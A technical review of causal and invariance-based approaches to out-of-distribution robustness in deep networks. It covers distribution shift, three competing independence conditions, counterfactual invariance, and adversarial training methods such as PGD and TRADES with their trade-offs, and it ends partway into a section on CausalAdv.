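# Causal and invariance-based approaches to out-of-distribution robustness of deep networks

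## Distribution shift, causal graphs and three kinds of invariance

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Deep networks, the many-layered models used to recognize images and text, often lack it. A network may label photographs from the collection it was trained on almost perfectly, then fail on photographs of the same things from another country or camera. Many proposed training methods try to fix this by making the network rely on whatever stays the same across data sources. These methods use ideas from the study of cause and effect to define what that is, but their definitions differ.

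### Distribution shift in practice

A distribution gives the probability of every combination of an input X, such as an image, and a label Y, such as the species it shows. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training data.

Camera traps, which are motion-triggered wildlife cameras, make the effect easy to measure because each one stays in place and its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The kinds of animals were the same and their overall frequencies were similar, so the change of location probably accounts for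 most of the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.5.

Larger models still have this problem. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap images after training there with a small add-on network, but 16.17% on American ones. Some of that fall may be due to differences in species rather than scenery. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, isolated the effect of scenery by editing objects from 33 classes into 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, though some classes barely changed and others lost more than 50. Editing artefacts may have contributed. They also tested CLIP on an older benchmark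 that sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set, supposedly by how unusual the background is. CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy set and 47% of the hard one, yet the proportion of errors they could trace to the background was nearly the same, at 6% and 7%. Most mistakes were confusions between look-alike species, which illustrates that what changed between two datasets cannot be identified from a drop in accuracy alone.

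Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Conditional shift is a change in P(X | Y), and concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting the data or aligning features across sources can often deal with part of a covariate, label or conditional shift, but neither can guarantee anything under concept shift. These categories can overlap, because by Bayes' rule a change in the label proportions alone also changes P(Y | X). The choice of method depends on which part of the distribution stays fixed, since that is the part a method can exploit.

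### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, it looks for the function f that minimizes the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is. The sum runs over all the data in one pool, wherever they came from.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard example of failure under distribution shift. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. To address this, the paper assumes that the data come from separate environments, such as different hospitals, cameras or countries, each with its own distribution, and that data from different environments are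 kept apart. Shuffling them together, which is routine in machine learning, destroys the evidence of which correlations hold everywhere and which vary. With the environments kept apart, one can aim for a low worst-case risk, max over e of Rᵉ(f), where Rᵉ(f) is the average loss in environment e and e ranges over both the training environments and those not yet sampled.

A made-up example shows how ERM can produce a classifier that relies on grass. Suppose cows and camels are equally common. In environment 1, grass appears behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels; in environment 2, behind 60% and 40%. In both, the animal's shape indicates the right species 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. When the two clues conflict, a classifier that sees only these clues does best by following the more reliable one. Predicting "cow" when there is grass and "camel" otherwise is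 right 90% of the time in environment 1 and 60% in environment 2, so if more than two thirds of the pooled pictures come from environment 1, background is more reliable than shape and ERM learns to follow it. Where 10% of cows and 90% of camels stand on grass, that classifier is right only 10% of the time, even though training correctly picked the better clue in the pooled data.

Shape is a core feature here, meaning a part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. In statistics, "spurious" describes any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tide height and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on the phase of the moon, although moving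 the water would not change the light. A non-causal correlation like this can be stable across environments, and relying on it then does not make predictions worse.

### Causal graphs and the direction of prediction

A causal graph draws each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow, with no loops. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, introduce it with a farmer's sprinkler. The season T affects how long the farmer runs the sprinkler, D, and how much rain falls, R; sprinkler and rain together determine how slippery the pavement is, S. The graph lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable:

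p(t, d, r, s) = p(t) p(d | t) p(r | t) p(s | d, r).

Observing that a sprinkler ran for ten minutes is different from making it run for ten minutes. Selecting the days on which it happened to run that long gives p(s | d), and those days will cluster in particular seasons, with those seasons' rain. An intervention, written do(D = d), sets the sprinkler to ten minutes whatever the season. It deletes the factor p(d | t) and leaves the other three unchanged. Causal graphs are useful for reasoning about distribution shifts because many shifts also alter one mechanism and leave the rest intact. The graph itself has to come partly from outside knowledge, though, because, as Kaddour and colleagues point out, a graph in which slippery pavement causes rain can imply exactly the same independences as the one in which rain causes slippery pavement.

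In the photographs, species and landscape both cause the pixels. Landscape does not cause species, but the two are associated because farmers keep cows where there is grass. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, define a spurious factor as a cause of the input that does not cause the label but is statistically associated with it. Their example is a network that screened retina photographs for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. Room lighting affects the photograph. If staff more often leave the light on for patients who see badly, lighting also predicts the disease, and how strongly can differ between clinics. The way people collect data can also create such associations. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset of reviews that includes only films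 with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score in that sample.

In causal prediction the input X causes the label Y, and in anti-causal prediction the label causes the input. The distinction goes back to Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012). *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives handwriting as an example of anti-causal prediction, since a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The paper assumes that the mechanism turning causes into effects carries no information about how common each cause is, so one can change without the other. Under this assumption, P(Y | X) in causal prediction should stay the same when P(X) changes, which is covariate shift. In anti-causal prediction, P(X | Y) should stay the same when P(Y) changes, which is label shift, but P(Y | X) will change. Even in the causal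 case a model may need refitting, since from finite data it learns P(Y | X) well only where training inputs were plentiful.

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal, including recognizing objects in images. The type of input does not determine a task's causal direction. Veitch and colleagues treat a film's star rating as a cause of the words in the review, but the number of "helpful" votes on a product review as an effect of its words, even though both tasks predict a number from text.

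### Three independences

Inside a deep network, the early layers turn the input X into a list of features, the representation φ(X), and a final classifier acts on that. Methods that aim at invariance mostly work by constraining φ. Three constraints recur, and each is a statement of independence involving the environment E. (A ⊥ B means that learning B tells nothing about A; A ⊥ B | C means that it tells nothing more once C is known.)

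- φ(X) ⊥ E: the features have the same distribution in every environment. Nobody could guess from the features which environment a picture came from.
- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y: the features of cows have the same distribution everywhere, and so do the features of camels, though the proportion of cows may vary.
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X): given the features, each label has the same probability in every environment. If a certain outline means "cow" with probability 0.8 in one country, it does so in all of them.

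Domain-adversarial training, which trains the features so that a second network cannot identify the environment from them, aims for φ ⊥ E. Variants that match the features class by class aim for φ ⊥ E | Y. Invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure that searches for input variables with a stable relation to the label, aims for Y ⊥ E | φ. Wang and Veitch remark that these three conditions often contradict one another, although each seems a reasonable reading of "rely on what stays the same".

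In the two environments of cows and camels, the background as the only feature passes φ ⊥ E, because grass is in half the pictures in both (half of 90% plus half of 10% in environment 1, and half of 60% plus half of 40% in environment 2). It fails φ ⊥ E | Y because the share of cows on grass falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and it fails Y ⊥ E | φ because P(cow | grass) also falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The shape feature passes all three tests here. Checking only φ ⊥ E therefore gives no reason to prefer shape to background, although the background is the feature a method should remove.

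Now suppose the background plays no part and cows go from 50% of the animals to 90%, while shape is still right 80% of the time for either species. The share of pictures with a cow-like shape rises from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which violates φ ⊥ E. The probability that a cow-like shape belongs to a cow rises from 0.80 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, which violates Y ⊥ E | φ. Only φ ⊥ E | Y still holds, so shape fails two of the three tests even though it is a core feature. The change also matters for prediction, because an animal with a camel-like shape is now more likely to be a cow than a camel (0.18/0.26, or about 0.69).

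A feature that causes the label can satisfy Y ⊥ E | φ but fail the other two conditions. Suppose smoking, φ, raises the risk of some disease from 10% to 30% in every hospital, and that 20% of patients smoke in one hospital and 50% in another. Y ⊥ E | φ holds because the risk given smoking status is the same in both hospitals. The other two conditions fail because the share of smokers differs between the hospitals, both among all patients and among those with the disease (43% in the first hospital and 75% in the second).

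| Feature | What differs between environments | φ ⊥ E | φ ⊥ E, given Y | Y ⊥ E, given φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (spurious) | how often each species stands on grass | holds | fails | fails |
| Shape (core, an effect of the label) | the share of cows | fails | holds | fails |
| Smoking (core, a cause of the label) | the share of smokers | fails | fails | holds |

These clashes would also occur with other numbers. With two classes, the overall distribution of a feature is a mixture of its distributions among cows and among camels. φ ⊥ E | Y requires both class distributions to stay fixed across environments. If the share of cows changes, the mixture therefore changes by the change in share times the difference between the class distributions. For the shape feature, this is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24, the increase from 0.50 to 0.74. The mixture stays the same only if the class distributions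 are identical, in which case the feature is useless for telling the classes apart. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove more generally that when label proportions differ between environments, no representation can satisfy both φ ⊥ E and φ ⊥ E | Y, provided that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

The conflict between φ ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E | φ follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a cow-like shape is a cow equal the prior odds of a cow times 0.8/0.2. As the prior odds rise from 1 to 9, the odds for a cow-like shape rise from 4 to 36, and odds of 36 to 1 correspond to the probability of 0.97 given above. Only a feature that never errs avoids the conflict, because certainty does not depend on the prior, and real features do err.

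Label proportions in a new hospital or country usually differ from those in the old one, so it is hard to avoid choosing among the conditions, and a wrong choice reduces accuracy. A method that imposed φ ⊥ E | Y on the two hospitals would have to discard smoking, which causes the disease. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, give the same warning in general terms and, following a theorem of Wang and Veitch, tie each condition to its own causal structure.

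Satisfying an invariance condition does not by itself show that a representation is useful. A representation that maps every image to the same constant satisfies φ ⊥ E and φ ⊥ E | Y in any data, and satisfies Y ⊥ E | φ whenever the label proportions are the same across environments. Methods therefore combine an invariance condition with an ordinary training loss, and the relative weight of the two is another hyperparameter to set.

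### Counterfactual invariance

All three independences concern proportions in a population. A more demanding requirement concerns one picture at a time. Let Z be the spurious factor, here the landscape, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z been set to z with everything else left as it was. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

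with exceptions of probability zero. Take one particular cow, photographed on grass, and imagine the same cow in the same pose and at the same moment on sand. The prediction has to be the same for both.

Counterfactual invariance implies an independence (which one depends on the causal graph), but the independence does not imply counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with a pair of coin flips, and their example also works with the animals. Suppose half of them face left and half face right, regardless of landscape. A classifier outputs "cow" for left-facing animals on grass and right-facing animals on sand, and "camel" otherwise. It outputs "cow" for half the pictures of each landscape, so its output is independent of the landscape. Yet swapping the landscape behind any animal changes the output.

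Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences puts any bound on how often a prediction would stay the same if the landscape were swapped. For a yes-or-no output split evenly on both landscapes, the same observed data are consistent with any proportion of answers staying the same, from none to all. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it uses no input downstream of Z. If the landscape influences every feature a network could compute, for instance through reflected light, that leaves only constant functions. This result does not cover continuous variables, so how far it applies to real images is an open question.

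Veitch and colleagues acknowledged this gap from the start. They describe the matching independence as roughly the closest substitute that observed data allow, and report that enforcing it brought text classifiers close to counterfactual invariance in their experiments. Someone who can produce both versions of an input can compare the model's outputs directly. For example, a tester can change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues do something similar for images by editing the backgrounds. The check depends on the quality of the edit and covers only the factors that the tester thought to vary.

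The names of adversarial training, domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimization and related methods are a poor guide to what their objectives require of a network. Which of the three independences, if any, does a given method enforce, and does it ever achieve the stronger condition of counterfactual invariance?

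## Adversarial training: what the worst-case objective demands of a network

Adversarial training enforces none of the three independences. It comes from research on attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network's answer changes but a person's would not. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that recognized 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. When they nudged each pixel in whichever direction raised the network's loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

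### The min-max objective

Their remedy is to train on attacked inputs. Instead of the average loss, they choose the network's parameters θ to minimize

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, and the label y does not change. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, so no colour value can change by more than about 3% of its range.

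The inner maximization is an attack and the outer minimization is training. Mądry and colleagues alternate between them, using projected gradient descent (PGD) for the attack:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss.
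3. Move every pixel a fixed step α in that direction: x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times (seven, with steps of 2/255, in their CIFAR-10 training).
6. Update the network's weights by an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images, with the original labels.

With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Step 6 relies on Danskin's theorem, which says that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here because most deep networks are not smooth and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

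PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though rare exceptions could exist. Training against a weak attack is a problem, however, because with large budgets, networks trained against a single-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

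Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. Network size also mattered, because small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training predicted one class for every image when trained against PGD.

### TRADES

A network can fail under attack because it was wrong to begin with, or because it was right but a small change flips its answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

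robust error = natural error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Lowering one term can raise the other. In their toy example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both counts. On the robust measure, the useless classifier wins.

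Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

E[ L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(X), f(X′)) ], with the maximum over all X′ within ε of X.

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions for an image and its worst neighbour, whether or not either is right. In the usual implementation, described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of label probabilities, which is zero only if they are identical.

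The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to classify. A larger CIFAR-10 network with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% on unaltered images and 56.6% under attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's network under the same attack.

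### An invariance to small moves in pixel space

Both objectives push the network towards a nearly constant output around each training image. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a worst-case loss of L means that the correct label gets a probability of at least e^(−L) everywhere within the budget. If L is 0.1, that probability stays between 0.90 and 1. TRADES asks for constancy directly. In symbols, the demand is

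f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training and counterfactual invariance both compare two versions of one picture, but they differ in which changes they consider. Counterfactual invariance concerns changes in one cause, such as the landscape, however many pixels that alters, whereas adversarial training considers every change below a certain size, regardless of what could have caused it. The two overlap when a cause has only tiny effects. For example, if faint sensor noise never changes a picture by more than ε, a network whose output stays constant under all changes up to ε is also counterfactually invariant to that noise.

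Replacing grass with sand changes most background pixels by far more than 3%. Consider a classifier that averages the greenness of the background and answers "cow" above some threshold. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 3% can change the average by at most 3%. If pastures and deserts differ in average greenness by more than 6%, and the threshold lies halfway between them, no permitted attack changes the answer. In the earlier example of cows and camels, this classifier is right 90% of the time in environment 1 even under attack, while shape is right at most 80% of the time. If most of the training data comes from environment 1, training on the worst-case objective therefore favors background over shape, as ERM did. The background violates both φ ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E | φ in that example, but no term in the objective measures either violation, because the objective doesn't include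 environments, the distribution of features within a class, or causes.

A later method, CausalAdv, does start from a causal graph, but it needs further assumptions to derive an adversarial objective from it. Adversarial training may still change how much a network relies on backgrounds in practice, and for linear regression the change has a closed form.

### Protection against nearby distributions

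Adversarial training also has a reading in terms of distribution shift. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving individual examples, given a cost c(z, z₀) for moving example z₀ to z. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a duality result for this distance W. For any price γ ≥ 0 and training distribution P₀,

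max over P of { E_P[L(Z)] − γ W(P, P₀) } = E_P₀[ max over z of { L(z) − γ c(z, Z) } ].

On the left, an adversary replaces the whole distribution, with a penalty of γ per unit of distance. On the right, an adversary alters each example separately, with the same penalty. The two sides are equal because the distance a distribution moves is the average distance its examples move, so the best overall change consists of the best change to each example. Training against attacks on individual images is therefore the same as training against shifted distributions.

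This equality holds when the attacker's objective penalizes moving an image. Mądry's attacker can instead move each image up to a fixed distance, and Sinha and colleagues show that the resulting loss is only a lower bound on the worst case within a fixed Wasserstein distance. Suppose the Wasserstein constraint limits the average squared distance moved to ε². With 100 images, an attacker could then leave 99 alone and move one by 10ε. A limit of ε on each image rules that out. This per-image limit corresponds exactly to a limit on a different distance between distributions, which measures the longest single move instead of the average squared move.

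Sinha and colleagues can also certify an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but they can compute it reliably only when the network is smooth and the penalty on perturbations is high enough to keep them small. For networks built from ReLUs, a common non-smooth unit, they prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. When larger perturbations are allowed, their method becomes a heuristic like the other methods, and it performed worse than those methods in their experiments.

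The guarantee's usefulness depends on which distributions count as close to the training data. For classification, Sinha and colleagues treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so every distribution they consider has the same label proportions as the training data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a rise in the share of cows from 50% to 90%, however large the budget. It very likely doesn't cover a new camera-trap location either, since turning photographs of one hillside into photographs of another means changing most pixels by a large amount.

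### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary networks, which are easy to attack, classify images using real patterns that people cannot see. With labels y = ±1, they call a feature f useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0, meaning that it correlates with the label. A feature is robustly useful if this correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

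Suppose that feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B predicts the class correctly 98% of the time, and A 84%. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.2 toward the other class, A is still correct 79% of the time, but the shift swaps B's two averages, so B is correct only 2% of the time.

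For two Gaussian classes like these, Ilyas and colleagues work out what training against an ℓ2 attacker does. The network learns the correct averages but the wrong variances. If the true covariance matrix is Σ, then for small enough budgets it learns

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ, unrelated to the λ in TRADES, shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 100, A's learned variance rises from 1 to 1.02 and B's from 0.0025 to 0.016. The classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so A's weight hardly changes while B's drops from 40 to about 6. Which features lose weight depends only on their geometry. The formula would treat a core feature with B's numbers in the same way as a spurious one.

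For real images, they built new training sets. In one experiment they took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer of features matched those of the original. The result kept the original's label. This should preserve the features that the robust network uses and make all others uninformative. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. Accuracy on the original test set, with ℓ2 budgets, was as follows:

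| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's features | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network gained some robustness without being trained on adversarial examples, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data rather than the training procedure. But it gained less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training achieved at the larger budget.

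In their second, more surprising experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every image in the new training set has the wrong label. They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every cat as a deer. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with random relabelling and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence because a network that had learned the visible features would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero, so the 43.7% must come from the perturbations.

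Critics disputed how much non-robust features explain. Gabriel Goh found that with random relabelling, a little of the visible signal leaks into the new labels and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Goh also pointed out that a useful robust feature combined with useless noise can count as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but reply that networks trained on such combinations would not have generalized. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing that generalizes, so at least some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues agree that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

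The interpretation of these results is still open. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that overfitting to a particular training set cannot be the whole explanation, and suggests that people may miss these features because human perception is less acute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

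Work on distribution shift needs to distinguish non-robust features from spurious ones. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features predict the label on new images from the same source as the training images, but they did not test whether this remains true in new environments. The landscape behind an animal is a robust feature, even though it is spurious. The fine texture of the animal's coat could be non-robust and core, in which case adversarial training would teach a network to ignore a feature it should use.

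### Too much invariance

A network can also respond too little to changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this with an invertible network, whose full output determines the input exactly. Part of the output gives the class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. They combined the class scores of one ImageNet picture with the unused part of another's output and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 classes. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a standard network, ResNet-152.

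These networks had ordinary training, so adversarial training did not cause the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use other features once some feature predicts the label well enough. To test this, they added a clue to MNIST images, either one pixel whose position encoded the digit or a background texture matched to it. Networks made almost no errors while the clue was there. A ResNet then got 73.8% of digits wrong without the pixel and 87.8% wrong with shuffled textures, although the digits had not changed. Their alternative loss trains a second classifier to read the label from the part of the output that the first ignores, and trains the network to prevent this. In the invertible network, it cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, but only from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures.

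Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens because distance in pixels does not match difference in meaning. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network whose output stayed constant within that distance would correctly ignore the noise but also miss the pineapple. A smaller perturbation budget avoids this error but leaves the network vulnerable to larger changes that do not affect the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this flaw is as hard as the classification task itself.

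To measure the effect, they altered MNIST digits to look like other digits while staying within an ℓ∞ budget, and asked 40 people to label them. With a budget of 0.3, the automated procedure changed people's answers for 21% of the digits. On those digits, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD with that budget never did. Another network was proven to keep at least 87% test accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered within that limit, it matched the original labels 96% of the time and the labels people gave the altered digits 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label.

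Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how such a network can do well on ordinary test data. The true label depends on a feature that takes the values +½ and −½, so any attack larger than ½ can reverse its sign. A second feature takes the values +1 and −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in general, but nearly always agrees with it in a cleaned-up training set. A network that must withstand attacks of size 0.99 can do so by using only the second feature. In this report's terms that feature is spurious, and training with a large budget favors it because it is robust. MNIST has features of this kind, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 and survives large perturbations. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

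A budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these results do not carry over directly to colour photographs. They do show that a larger budget changes what the network must do, as well as making the requirement stricter.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack with a budget of 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a large network, modified after training with a step from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their averages. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 without that step as the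 leader. Bunzel's models all date from 2024 or earlier, so there may be better ones by now. Accuracy under attack has risen a lot since Mądry's 45.8%, but the best model in Bunzel's analysis still misclassifies almost a quarter of the test images under attack.

The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported a robust accuracy of 47.6% for its best model. With *MeanSparse*, two larger networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, reach about 62% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and 78% to 79% accuracy on unaltered images. This attack is weaker than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 the leading model scores 78.2% under PGD, three points more than under AutoAttack, so the ImageNet figure under AutoAttack is probably also lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generates its test images with robust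 versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and concludes that robust networks do not necessarily sort images as people do.

Robust training needs more data than ordinary training. In a theoretical model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. The extra images do not need human labels, because the TRADES penalty compares two predictions without using the true label. In robust self-training, described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, an ordinary network first labels the extra images, and the robust network then trains on them together with the original data.

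The extra images can also come from a generative model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with computation, accounting for the quality of these synthetic images. Even with unlimited data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The predicted ceiling on robust accuracy is near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. The human score comes from a small study, but it suggests that excessive invariance is already a concern at the perturbation sizes in common use.

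Robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compares robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust ones lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. All the ImageNet comparisons use identical architectures, but about half of the comparisons across the whole benchmark use only similar ones. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% on unaltered images, about 13 points below the best ordinary model. This loss is sometimes avoidable. Accuracy and robustness conflict on Zhang's alternating intervals, but Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which one classifier achieves both perfectly. On those data, adversarial training produces that classifier, while ordinary training produces an accurate one that is easy to attack.

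## CausalAdv: adversarial training derived from a causal graph

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) derive a training objective from a causal graph and show that adversarial training is a special case of it. They also use the graph to argue that networks are easy to attack because they rely on spurious correlations. If both arguments hold, adversarial training is a causal method, although its min-max objective doesn't refer to causes and researchers first developed it without a causal graph.

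### The causal graph

The graph sorts the causes of an image X into content C, which also causes the label Y, and style S, which does not:

S → X ← C → Y.

In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape would be content and the lighting would be style. Zhang, Gong and colleagues assume in their graph that content and style are independent. They drew the graph from general knowledge because methods that infer graphs from data struggle with images.

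An attack adds a perturbation δ to the image X, so the network receives X̃ = X + δ. The causal graph has arrows to δ from X, the label and the network's weights θ, since an attacker uses all three to find the direction that raises the loss. Removing the arrow from θ represents an attacker who has no access to the weights, while removing the arrow from X represents a single perturbation meant to work on every image.

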